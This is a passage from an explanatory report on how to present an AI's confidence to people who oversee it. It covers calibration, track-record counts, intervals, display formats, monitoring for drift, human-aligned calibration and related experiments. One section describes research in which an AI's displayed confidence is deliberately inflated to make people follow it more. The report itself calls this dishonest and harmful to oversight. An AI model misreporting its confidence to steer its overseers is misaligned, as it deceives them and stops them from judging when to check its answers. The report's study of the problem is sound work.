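Averaging the two percentages wouldn't help. Say 500 of the 1,000 patients were elderly, 150 were diabetic and 25 were both. The AI made 25 errors on elderly patients (95% accuracy) and 45 on diabetic ones (70% accuracy). It could have been wrong about all 25 elderly diabetics or none of them, so the two percentages are compatible with any accuracy from 0% to 100% for elderly diabetics like the new patient.

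The hospital could look up those 25 patients directly. But the new patient is also a woman and a former smoker. Matching on each added detail can change the figure and leaves fewer patients to count. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, point out that no past patient will match the new one in every way, so the group has to include people who differ from her in some respect.

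Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Roth and Tolbert illustrate it with a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Alfred was a spectator, so the chance that he didn't pay seems to be 99%. But he is a former Boy Scout, and nine of the ten scouts paid, which makes it 10%. He is also Canadian, and two of the three Canadians paid, which makes it 33%. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so there is no record of others to look up. Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that every major interpretation of probability runs into this problem, and he doubts that a rule such as "use the narrowest group with reliable statistics" will solve it.

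### One figure for overlapping groups

With multicalibrated scores, the designer can count the past patients who received the same corrected score as the new patient, whichever groups they belong to. In this example, the corrected score has only three levels, and the new patient's score is 90%.

| Corrected score | Right, elderly patients | Right, diabetic patients | Right, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
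| 98% | 343 of 350 | no patients | 637 of 650 |
| 90% | 126 of 140 | 45 of 50 | 180 of 200 |
| 60% | 6 of 10 | 60 of 100 | 90 of 150 |
| All scores | 475 of 500 (95%) | 105 of 150 (70%) | 907 of 1,000 (91%) |

The group totals differ because diabetic patients get the 60% score much more often. Within each score level, the groups' track records match, so "180 of 200" is a fair figure for both elderly and diabetic patients. In real data, they would match only to within the chosen tolerance.

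Elderly diabetics are still not covered unless the developer lists them separately. If 20 of the patients at the 90% level were both elderly and diabetic, all five errors on diabetic patients at that level could have been among those 20. In that worst case, the AI would have been right for 15 of the 20, or 75%, whereas the two original percentages were compatible with 0%.

Hu (2024) argues in *Does calibration mean what they say it means* that adding groups helps with the reference class problem but does not solve it. In Hu's example, an algorithm gives many people a risk score of 8. Among them, the predicted outcome happens to 80% of every racial group and every age group, but to 92.5% of the men and 67.5% of the women. Emily is white, 20 years old and female. Her risk is 80% if she is classed by race or by age, 67.5% by sex, and 70% by all three together. Calibrating the score by sex as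 well would fix this case, but classing Emily by her other traits could give different risks again.

Two models can also pass all the same tests yet give the same patient different probabilities, such as 90% and 60%. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) proposes a way to reduce such disagreements. The developer takes the cases where the models differ substantially and separates those where the first model's prediction is higher from those where the second's is. In the larger of these two sets, the models predict clearly different averages, so at least one of them must be wrong. The developer measures the true average, corrects the model that missed it, and repeats the process. Roth and Tolbert estimate, leaving out constants, that about 34,000 checked cases would bring two fairly accurate models to within five percentage points of each other on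 95% of cases. Roth and colleagues suggest spending more time on the people about whom the models still disagree, for instance by referring them to a panel of experts. A display could mark those cases instead of showing one model's number as if it were settled.

An overseer may not need the true probability for a single patient. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) treats every probability as the output of a method somebody chose, and looking up a frequency in a table is one of the simplest methods. On this view, probabilities are useful when they add up to about the number of events that happen, over a set of events that matter equally. If the doctor accepts 200 answers, each with a 90% score, about 20 should be wrong, and the doctor can plan for that without knowing which 20. But missing a case of pneumonia is usually worse than a false alarm, so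 the totals have to be right for each kind of error separately.

### How many past cases are enough?

An interval shows how much weaker a record of 18 of 20 is than one of 180 of 200. For a share *p* of right answers in *n* cases, one standard 95% interval, known as the Wilson interval, is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), where *z* = 1.96.

This gives 70% to 97% for 18 of 20, compared with 85% to 93% for 180 of 200. (The simpler textbook formula, *p* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives 77% to 103% for 18 of 20, but accuracy can't exceed 100%.) A doctor who is right for 80% of such patients has good reason to follow an AI with the longer record. With the shorter record, there is a real chance that the AI is less accurate than the doctor.

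Researchers sometimes have even less data. Cao and colleagues checked the calibration of their skin cancer model on 50 images sorted into ten score levels, an average of five per level. If an AI is right in four of five cases, the interval for its accuracy runs from 38% to 96%. The frequencies in their display came from the calibrated score, not from a tally of past images, so they did not show how much evidence there was.

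A designer who has only 20 cases can merge them with a neighbouring group or score level. This makes the interval narrower, but the figure then describes a more mixed set of patients. A compromise is to pool the estimates, which means moving each small group's figure part of the way towards the wider average:

pooled share = (right answers + *m* × wider share) / (*n* + *m*).

Here *m* is the weight given to the wider average, measured in cases, and statisticians choose a larger *m* when groups tend to be alike. Suppose the AI was right in 12 of 20 cases in a small group and in 90% of cases overall. With *m* = 20, the pooled share is (12 + 18) / 40, or 75%. If the group's record were 120 of 200, the pooled share would be 63%.

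Pooling usually makes estimates more accurate on average. But it overstates the AI's accuracy in groups where the AI is much worse than usual, which is where the doctor most needs a warning. Showing a pooled estimate as a count would also be misleading. If the AI got 12 of 20 cases right and pooling raised the estimate to 75%, a display of "15 of 20" would include three right answers that never happened.

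### Should the overseer see the interval?

Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that developers should report the uncertainty of each risk estimate. In their example from a model of breast cancer recurrence, a patient has an estimated risk of 80%, and a doctor could say that of 100 people with the same estimate, "between about 78 and 100 will have a recurrence by five years".

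That wording is slightly too confident. The interval estimates the AI's long-run accuracy, and the number of right answers in any particular group of 100 cases varies more because of chance. The pneumonia AI's interval is 85% to 93%, but the number of right answers in the next 100 cases would fall outside 85 to 93 about a quarter of the time. It is safer to present the range as an estimate of the AI's accuracy than as a prediction about a future group of patients.

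Riley and colleagues don't think doctors should always tell patients about this uncertainty. Hearing about it can make patients anxious, and many people find even a single risk figure hard to understand. Overseers differ from patients because they make the same kind of decision many times and can often ask for more information. If a doctor overseeing an AI has to accept or override its answer immediately, the best estimate matters most. The interval is more useful when the doctor could order another scan or ask a colleague, because a wide interval is a reason to do so.

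Some evidence suggests that people notice how many cases a track record covers. Zukerman and Maruf (2024), in *Communicating Uncertainty in Explanations of the Outcomes of Machine Learning Models*, showed 28 people an AI's predictions about heart disease, first without a track record and then with one. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to accept the prediction rose by an average of 0.43 when the record covered 200 people and fell by 0.23 when it covered 20. The percentages were 90% or 65% for both record sizes. In a second experiment, 29 people saw the percentage alone before they saw the count, and the size of the record made no significant difference.

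This study is small, and each combination of record size and percentage appeared with only one predicted outcome, so the scenarios could explain part of the effect. Even if the effect is real, it isn't clearly an improvement. People seem to have treated a short record as a bad one, but 18 of 20 is a reason to look more carefully, not a sign that the AI is wrong.

### What counts as right?

Suppose the AI's answer for the new patient is "pneumonia". The hospital could show the doctor any of these figures, all of which are true.

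| What the display counts | Record | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 907 of 1,000 | 91% |
| All "pneumonia" answers | 84 of 120 | 70% |
| All answers with this confidence score | 180 of 200 | 90% |

The 91% is close to the right figure only by luck, since it would be the same if the patient had a score of 60%. The 70% is too low for this patient because 80 of the 120 "pneumonia" answers had the 60% score, and hers is one of the other 40. A doctor who is right for 80% of such patients would override the AI after seeing 70% and accept its answer after seeing 90%.

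As with the fraud alarms, the third figure is a fair summary only if the AI is about equally accurate for both answers at that score. That condition holds here, since the AI was right in 36 of the 40 "pneumonia" answers with the 90% score. The designer could show "36 of 40" instead, which is more specific but has a wide interval of 77% to 96%.

The wording has to make clear what the figure measures. In Zukerman and Maruf's display, the AI had looked at 200 residents similar to the reader, and "it correctly predicted that 180 (90%) were at risk". A reader can't tell whether the other 20 were false alarms or people the AI had correctly classified as safe. "It predicted that 200 people were at risk, and 180 of them were" would remove the doubt.

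Designers should also include the percentage, because the denominator neglect described earlier can distort comparisons between two records. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* describes an experiment in which 5 of 100 patients who took a drug died, compared with 80 of 800 who didn't take it. The drug halved the death rate, but 71% of people with low numeracy and 25% of those with high numeracy overestimated its benefit.

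### Icon arrays, dot plots and traffic lights

An icon array is a grid of small figures, such as 100 people with 90 coloured in. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, recommends icon arrays because they show both the people affected and those who aren't. But *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* concludes there is little evidence that they work better than other charts for people with low numeracy. It cites a survey in which people on Medicaid, American health insurance for people with low incomes, understood bar graphs better.

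An icon array can also show a range. Recchia, Lawrence and Freeman (2021), in *Investigating the presentation of uncertainty in an icon array*, gave 1,300 people in the UK a fictional genetic report stating, for example, that "about 2 to 5 out of 8 women" develop ovarian cancer. Some saw only text. Others also saw eight icons, with the uncertain ones marked by grey shading, a gradual fade or arrows. None of the three designs was clearly best. People who saw icons remembered the numbers slightly better than those who saw only text, scoring 3.75 out of 8 compared with 3.15.

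In earlier interviews, one person mistook the grey figures for women who had not had treatment. People rated the risk of breast cancer slightly higher with the arrow design, which showed the uncertain icons in solid black, than with text alone. Recchia and colleagues didn't measure whether people understood how uncertain the numbers were, so we can't tell from the experiment whether an icon array is a good way to show an interval.

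Quantile dot plots show a range of possible outcomes as a set of dots, each with the same probability. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) reports earlier findings that these plots helped people judge probabilities and make decisions. They are most useful for quantities such as how many minutes late a bus will be. An AI's answer is either right or wrong, so a dot plot of the AI's accuracy would be much the same as an icon array.

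Simple colours lose information. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) asked 104 people to choose replies to customer emails with the help of an AI that ranked eight possible answers. Half the participants saw a decimal score next to each answer, and the other half saw a traffic light. For two of the ten emails, the AI ranked the right answer second.

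| Scores of the AI's first and second choices | Traffic lights | Chose correctly with scores | Chose correctly with lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.24 | yellow and red | 51 of 53 | 43 of 51 |
| 0.57 and 0.43 | yellow and yellow | 35 of 53 | 45 of 51 |

A likely explanation is that the red light discouraged people from choosing the right answer to the first email, while two yellow lights made them read both answers to the second. The experiment suggests that a traffic light's effect depends on where the designer puts the boundaries between colours, but two such emails are too few to show which format is better in general.

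### Keeping the count up to date

A count applies to one version of the AI and one population. Riley and colleagues describe a test of the breast cancer model on new data, in which patients with an estimated risk of 20% had a real risk of roughly 25% to 45%. The gap could be due to chance, or the new patients may have differed from those the developers used to build the model.

When the developer updates the AI or corrects its scores again, patients move between score levels, so the hospital has to recount the track record using stored X-rays. It also has to keep checking new cases, because old X-rays can't show whether today's patients are different.

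Those cases have to be a random sample that includes answers the doctor accepted. If the hospital investigates only the answers that doctors doubted, the AI will look worse than it is. If the hospital never follows up "no pneumonia" answers, missed pneumonias will count as successes.

The hospital also needs a rule for when to act. It could check 50 recent answers at the 90% level and investigate if 10 or more are wrong. If accuracy had not changed, this rule would cause a false alarm about 2% of the time. If accuracy had fallen to 80%, the rule would detect the fall only 56% of the time. Checking 200 answers and investigating if 29 or more are wrong would detect the same fall about 98% of the time and cause a false alarm in about 3% of checks. Applying the 50-answer rule to 20 separate groups every month would produce at least one false alarm in roughly two months out of five, so a hospital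 with many groups needs stricter limits and larger samples.

While the hospital investigates, it should remove the count from the screen or mark it as out of date. The display should always include the dates of the checked cases, since an overseer who knows that the patients or the equipment have changed since then can treat the figure with more caution. For the 80-year-old patient with diabetes, the display could read:

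> We checked 200 patients from January to June 2026 who got the same confidence score from this version of the AI. Its answer ("pneumonia" or "no pneumonia") was right for 180 of them (90%). Its true accuracy at this score is probably between 85% and 93%.

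## Should the displayed confidence depend on what the overseer already knows?

A doctor who reads an X-ray with an AI's help has usually also met the patient. The AI's confidence can be accurate on average and still mislead, because the doctor can tell apart patients who look alike to the AI. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) argue that this helps explain why people struggle to use calibrated confidence. They propose adjusting the AI's confidence to account for what the person already believes.

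The theory covers yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a patient has pneumonia. Confidence here means the probability that the doctor or the AI assigns to the outcome, so an AI that shows 20% is giving an 80% chance that the patient doesn't have pneumonia.

### How two good opinions can conflict

Suppose a doctor sees 600 patients, half of whom have pneumonia. The doctor's suspicion is weak, moderate or strong, and the AI, which sees only the X-ray, shows a confidence of 40%, 50% or 80%. The table gives the number of patients with pneumonia in each combination. The pattern comes from a proof by Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, but the numbers are invented.

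| Doctor's suspicion | AI shows 40% | AI shows 50% | AI shows 80% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 of 100 | no patients | no patients | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Moderate | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | no patients | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Strong | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| All | 120 of 300 (40%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 300 of 600 |

The AI is perfectly calibrated, and pneumonia becomes more common as the doctor's suspicion grows. The best rule is to treat the three groups in which 80 of 100 patients have pneumonia, which gives the right decision for 480 of the 600 patients. But under that rule, when the doctor strongly suspects pneumonia, she treats the patient if the AI shows 40% and not if it shows 50%.

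Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez assume that a rational person would never do this. A doctor who treats a patient at one combination of their own confidence and the AI's would also treat a patient for whom either level was higher. The best rule that fits this assumption is to treat everyone the doctor strongly suspects, plus the moderately suspected patients for whom the AI shows 50%. This rule is right for 420 patients, while the doctor alone and the AI alone are each right for 360.

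The odd rule is "rational" only in the narrow sense that a doctor who had this table would be right to follow it. But nobody would guess the rule, and to discover it a doctor would have to track results for every combination of the two opinions. The proof shows that infinitely many such situations exist, even when the AI gives the exact probability based on everything it can see. It doesn't show how common they are.

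### Human-aligned calibration

The alignment error measures how badly the two opinions conflict. Write *h* for the person's confidence, *a* for the AI's and *Y* = 1 for the outcome. The maximum alignment error is the largest value of

P(*Y* = 1 | *a*, *h*) − P(*Y* = 1 | *a*′, *h*′), where *a* ≤ *a*′ and *h* ≤ *h*′.

It is the largest drop in the true chance of the outcome from one group of patients to another when neither the overseer nor the AI is less confident about the second group. In the table, the largest drop is 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.60. For example, among patients for whom the AI shows 50%, the true chance falls from 0.80 for those the overseer moderately suspects to 0.20 for those the overseer strongly suspects.

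An AI has human-aligned calibration, within a tolerance *α*, if its confidence is calibrated overall and no such drop is larger than *α*. The definition allows a small share of cases at each level of the person's confidence to be left out. If a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, some "rational" rule is then within 2.5*α* of the best possible accuracy, and it reaches that accuracy when alignment is perfect.

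Multicalibration, which makes confidence accurate within many groups at once, can achieve this if the groups are the levels of the person's own confidence. The developer sorts past patients by how strongly the doctor suspected pneumonia and corrects the AI's confidence separately at each level. A patient the doctor strongly suspected of having pneumonia who used to get 50% now gets 20%, and one who used to get 40% now gets 80%. The doctor can make 480 right decisions by treating whenever the AI shows 80%.

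To prove this, suppose that the displayed confidence is within *α*/2 of the true rate at every level of suspicion. Take two patient groups, A and B, where A's displayed confidence is no higher than B's. A's true rate is at most *α*/2 above its displayed confidence, and B's is at most *α*/2 below its displayed confidence. A's true rate can therefore exceed B's by at most *α*, as the definition requires.

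Each patient belongs to only one level of suspicion, so the developer can run an ordinary calibration method once per level. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez cite behavioural studies in which people's confidence fell into a few distinct levels, so the developer may need data for only a few groups.

However, the doctor must record a suspicion before seeing the AI's number, and the corrected number already reflects that suspicion. A doctor who sees 80% and raises it because the patient looked ill counts the same evidence twice. A display could warn against this by naming the group, as in "Of 100 patients with this score whom you strongly suspected of having pneumonia, 80 had it." If the correction were perfect, the software could make the decision itself, using the doctor's suspicion as one of its inputs.

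Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for the predicted pattern in existing data from 471 Americans, who judged paintings, city photographs, sarcastic comments and people's incomes with an AI's help. Participants generally moved towards "yes" as the AI's confidence rose, whatever they had thought beforehand, as the theory assumes. Participants with the AI's help did better than the AI alone only on the city photographs, where alignment was best. But the four tasks can differ in many other ways, and the researchers urge caution about this result.

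### The card game

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) tested alignment directly in an online card game with 703 participants. In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 of the pile's cards, guessed the colour of the drawn card and said how likely it was to be red. They then saw the AI's probability and could change their guess. They won or lost a point each round, and each point left at the end was worth £0.12.

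The researchers calibrated the AI by pairing piles. For example, the AI might show 60% for two piles, one 70% red and the other 50% red. That would be too low for the first and too high for the second, but right on average.

They controlled alignment by choosing which cards participants saw. In one group, the 21 cards were a fair sample. In a second group, the sample was skewed away from the AI's number, so the 70% pile looked redder than it was. In a third, it was skewed towards the AI's number and often past it. This made the 70% pile look less red than it was and the 50% pile look redder, so participants tended to be more confident of red when red was less likely.

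A fourth group saw the same kind of skewed samples as the third, but the researchers had corrected the AI's confidence by multicalibration, using data from 302 of the 703 participants.

| Cards participants saw | Maximum alignment error | Calibration error of the AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fair sample | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Skewed away from the AI's number | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Skewed towards the AI's number | 0.20 | 0.036 |
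| Skewed towards it, with corrected confidence | 0.12 | 0.033 |

Among the first three groups, the one with the worst alignment had the best measured calibration, so an ordinary calibration check would not have revealed the problem.

The main outcome was how often participants' final guess was the more common colour in the pile, which is the best choice whichever card the computer drew. When their first guess was not the more common colour, participants in the two better-aligned groups ended up choosing it at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the badly aligned group. The evidence for this was very strong, with odds of more than 100 to 1.

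Correcting the AI's confidence had a much smaller effect, raising the rate of best choices by about two percentage points whether the first guess had been right or wrong. The odds that this improvement was real were more than 100 to 1 when the first guess had been right, but only 2.59 to 1 (a probability of about 72%) when it had been wrong.

The smaller figure is the better guide for a designer because the 15-point gap came from changing what participants knew, which no display can do. In the better-aligned groups, the AI also disagreed with participants' first guesses more often, so it had more chances to correct them. Only the fourth group shows the effect of changing the AI's confidence without changing the cards. Even that comparison is slightly uneven, because the researchers excluded 17 people from the third group and 9 from the fourth for unusual answers to attention checks. However,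 the correction removed less than half of the alignment error, and the researchers expect a more thorough one to help more.

The results also only partly fit the original theory. According to the theory, poor alignment lowers the best accuracy a "rational" person can reach, but in this game that limit was almost the same in every group. Alignment must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the AI's advice easier to use.

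### Learning when to follow the AI

Alignment could also make it easier to learn from experience. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies someone who makes the same kind of decision many times and finds out each result. Without alignment, the person has to learn the right decision for every combination of their own confidence and the AI's, but with perfect alignment they only need to learn one cut-off on the AI's confidence for each level of their own. In the card game, with 4 levels of human confidence and 13 of AI confidence, that means learning 4 cut-offs instead of up to 52 decisions.

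The researchers measure the cost of learning by regret, the total value lost over *T* decisions compared with always following the best rule. With *H* levels of human confidence and *B* levels of AI confidence, and leaving out constants, they prove that regret is

- at least √(*H* × *B* × *T*) in the worst case without alignment,
- at most √(*H* × *T* × log *T*) with perfect alignment.

The second expression doesn't contain *B*, so a more finely graded AI confidence no longer makes learning slower.

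They then ran learning algorithms on data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that looked for cut-offs learned faster than one that treated every combination separately, except on the income task, where the chance of the outcome did not rise steadily with the AI's confidence. Faster learning did not require perfect alignment. People may learn differently than these algorithms do.

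The theory also requires the overseer to learn the result regardless of what they decide. This holds for a doctor who starts antibiotics while waiting for a laboratory test, but not for a bank, which never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Errors in how people report their confidence can also spoil the correction.

### Distorting the confidence on purpose

Another proposal was to give up accuracy and show whatever number leads to the best decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, started from the observation that people often ignore good advice. When participants guessed the period of a painting, they were right 64% of the time alone and 76% after seeing advice that was right 90% of the time. (The "AI" was the average answer of earlier participants.)

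Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a model to predict how people would respond to advice with a given confidence. They then searched for the distortion of that confidence that would make people's predicted final answers most accurate. The resulting distortion raised the displayed confidence without changing which answer the AI recommended. In a new experiment with 50 Americans per task, participants who saw the exaggerated numbers improved more on nearly all four tasks. In a British sample, final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for city photographs.

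The AI was better than the participants at these tasks, so almost anything that made them follow it more would have helped. The distortion also doesn't change how the AI's answers rank by confidence, so it can persuade people to follow the AI more often but gives them no new information about which answers to doubt.

Vodrahalli and colleagues agree that their AI can mislead users and that the method isn't suitable for practical use. Besides being dishonest, a false number stops overseers from weighing for themselves the harm of a mistake against the effort of checking. An overseer who should check every answer that is less than 75% likely to be right will accept some of them unchecked if the display turns 70% into 90%. A false count is even more plainly deceptive, because "right in 180 of 200 similar cases" is a claim about what actually happened.

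The benefit may also disappear as people learn. Participants in these experiments never found out which answers were right, so they had no chance to notice the exaggeration. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) estimates the effect of noticing it, using data from 1,501 Americans who judged whether statements were true with an AI's help. The distortion that looked best showed 100% whenever the real probability was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. If people always took these numbers at face value, they would be right 74.7% of the time. Once they learned what the numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% that people achieved with honest numbers. They would then read "100%" as "somewhere between 75% and 100%", which is less informative than the real probability.

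An underconfident AI may instead be useful for training people. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the probability that white blood cells were cancerous. They first practised with the correct answers, then with predictions from an AI that was right about 94% of the time, and finally took a test without help. One group saw the AI's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy. Another saw calibrated probabilities, and a third saw only the AI's answers.

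Only the group with the cautious AI became better calibrated. Their calibration error, measured as an average squared difference, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. Participants in all three groups had started out far too certain, and the calibrated AI was nearly certain about most cells, so it gave its users no reason to change. The group with the cautious AI became less certain in general but did not learn which cells were difficult, and their accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did.

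This distortion understates the AI's confidence, which may improve people's judgement in later cases, whereas the exaggeration Vodrahalli and colleagues used pushes people towards the AI's answer in the current one. The study of novices did not test whether better calibration would lead them to rely on an AI more appropriately, and it tested them straight after the practice, so the effect may not last. The researchers say their result doesn't justify secretly misreporting an AI's uncertainty. They recommend keeping the accurate probability available and disclosing any version changed for teaching.

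### Choosing what to show from how people respond

Agarwal and colleagues propose measuring how people respond to honest numbers and using the results to decide what the AI should show. They define *V*(*x*) as the share of decisions people get right when the AI gives a statement a probability *x* of being true. If the AI decided alone, it would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. People should decide when *V*(*x*) is higher than that, and the AI should decide when it is lower, because people who see its number then do worse than they would by following it.

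The same curve shows whether the AI should ever be vague. Suppose it could display either 50% for some statements and 90% for others, or 70% for all of them. The separate numbers are better if the average of *V*(0.5) and *V*(0.9) is higher than *V*(0.7). When that holds for every such pair, the curve is convex and the AI should always give its exact probability. Vagueness could help if people stopped thinking for themselves whenever the AI seemed sure.

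In the first stage of the experiment, each participant judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia and could look things up. The AI, GPT-4o, had no internet access. Participants were right 73.5% of the time and the AI alone 73.3%, but they were right on different statements. When the AI showed a 50% probability that a statement was true, participants were right 62% of the time. When it showed a probability below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than the AI. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it showed 50%. Even so, participants' accuracy was an approximately convex function of the displayed probability, so showing the exact probability was still best.

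The researchers used these results to predict how well five designs would work, then tested them on 2,000 new participants.

| Design | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide without the AI's number | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide after seeing one of three levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide after seeing the exact number | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its number | 74.8% | 74.7% |
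| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its number | 75.1% | 74.9% |

When people made every decision, showing them the AI's confidence number raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, and showing three confidence levels worked as well as exact numbers. Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about worked even better. A number near 50% adds little information for someone who can look up the answer, and showing people the AI's number on the remaining statements raised accuracy by only 0.2 points, which could be chance.

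The predictions assume that people's accuracy depends only on the number they see. This was not quite true, since people without the AI's number did better than predicted. This is probably because statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people. The error was small here, but it could be larger for experts whose knowledge overlaps more with the AI's.

Participants underused the AI mainly because they were too confident in their own judgment. When they said a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while getting people to weigh the AI's number properly would add only 0.1. An earlier study found the opposite among radiologists, who judged their own skill well but gave the AI too little weight. A clearer display of the AI's record might therefore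 help the radiologists, while the fact-checkers needed a record of their own mistakes.

A statistical model that combined each participant's final judgement with the AI's probability was right 75.3% of the time, barely better than the 74.9% from dividing up the cases. Adjusting the AI's confidence to what each participant thought would therefore have added little. The potential gain was larger, about two percentage points, where a person must make every decision.

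The case for having people decide everything weakens as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which had internet access. They assumed that people would respond to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. The model alone was right on 86.4% of statements. If people saw its probability and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. With the best division of labour, people would decide 13.9% of the statements and accuracy would be 86.7%. The model may be more accurate than this, because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent mistakes that the researchers checked.

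### When the overseer knows something the system can't see

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked in the fact-checking experiment because the AI's uncertainty was a good guide to when people would do better. Nalisnick and colleagues show why this may fail with experts. The software that assigns cases has to distinguish those where the person is stronger from those where the AI is, and the distinctions get finer as the person's expertise increases. If a doctor outperforms the AI because of something a patient said in the examination room, the software can't identify which patients to send to the doctor, since it has no record of the conversation.

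Many methods for combining the two opinions automatically use only the person's answer, such as "pneumonia", and treat a doctor who is 55% sure the same as one who is 95% sure. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that the combined prediction then generally loses the calibration of the doctor's own judgement, even if the software makes the best possible use of the answer. One popular method also assumes that the doctor's and the AI's errors are unrelated once the true answer is known. This assumption becomes less plausible as the AI gets closer to an ideal predictor, which makes the combined confidence less accurate.

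Human-aligned calibration requires asking doctors how sure they are before they see the AI's number, which would preserve some of this information. But Agarwal and colleagues warn that people may exaggerate if they know the system will use their answer. A doctor who wants a patient treated could report a stronger suspicion than they have, and the corrected confidence would then be wrong for that patient.

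## Does showing confidence as a frequency change how people rely on an AI?

People generally rely more on an AI when it displays higher confidence. There is much less evidence that a count such as "90 out of 100" affects them more than "90%" does. One experiment found a large advantage for counts, but it had only 50 participants and used a confusing sentence. Another tested a display very close to "right in 180 of 200 similar cases" and found that adding the count made people little more or less willing to accept an AI's prediction.

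### How people respond to displayed confidence

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues expressed an AI's confidence as a count, but did not compare it with a percentage. They paid 72 people to guess from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, with a small bonus for each right answer. After guessing, participants could keep their answer or switch to the AI's. Half of them also saw how many times out of 10 the AI was right "on individuals similar to this one".

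Participants who saw this count switched to the AI more often when its confidence was above 80%, and slightly less often when it was below 60%. Those who didn't see it switched about equally often at every level. The count had the same effect when participants had to decide whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it.

Their decisions were no more accurate, and the set-up helps explain why. The AI was right 75% of the time and the participants 65%, and the AI was more accurate at every level of confidence. Someone who knew only the AI's confidence would therefore have done best to always follow the AI, even when the count was low. When the count was high, participants' initial answers seldom differed from the AI's, so the extra switching changed few answers.

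Explaining the AI's predictions did not have the same effect as showing the count. Nine more people saw a bar chart of how much each fact about a person had influenced the AI's prediction. They switched about as often when the AI's confidence was low as when it was near 100%.

### What happens when the confidence is wrong

Zhang and colleagues checked that their AI's confidence matched its accuracy, but developers don't always do this. *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when confidence is too high or too low. Participants judged whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw the AI's answer with its confidence as a percentage, and answered again.

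The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Each group had 42 people, who practised on 10 photographs and then judged another 30. In the first experiment, they got no help in judging the AI. In the second, new participants read at the start whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and found out during practice which answers were right.

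| AI's average confidence | Adoption rate, no help | Gain in accuracy, no help | Adoption rate, with help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40% | 6.5 points | 45% | 7.0 points |
| 70% (correct) | 57% | 11.9 points | 59% | 12.5 points |
| 80% (too high) | 70% | 7.2 points | 46% | 8.0 points |

Without help, most people took the percentage at face value. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI noticed it was overconfident, and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI noticed it was underconfident. When the percentage was ten points too high or too low, their accuracy was about five points lower. Participants with the overconfident AI took its advice more often than those with the calibrated AI but gained less from it, so much of the extra advice they accepted must have been wrong.

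This seems to conflict with the experiments by Vodrahalli and colleagues, in which exaggerated confidence improved people's decisions. The likely reason is that their participants were much worse than the AI at judging paintings, while people judging Li and colleagues' photographs without an AI were right 65% of the time, only five points below the AI. If the calibrated group started from about that level, they finished at about 77%, better than the AI alone. Li and colleagues' participants had useful knowledge of their own, and exaggerated confidence led people to give it up.

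With help in judging the AI, about three quarters of participants now recognised that its confidence was too high or too low, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Those with the overconfident AI accepted wrong advice less often but rejected right advice more often. They lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before. The sensible response would have been to subtract ten points from each percentage.

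The warning may have contributed to this. Its example was an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. Ten practice photographs were too few for anyone to measure the real gap themselves. A warning that gave the correct size, such as "subtract about ten points", might have worked better. Correcting the confidence number before people see it is simpler than warning them about it.

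Li and colleagues also used a weak definition of calibration. They compared only the AI's average confidence with its overall accuracy, while individual scores varied by up to 15 points around the average. Under that definition, the AI's confidence doesn't have to be higher when it is right than when it is wrong. The experiment therefore provides evidence about how people respond to the general level of confidence, but much less about whether they can use the scores to judge which answers to trust.

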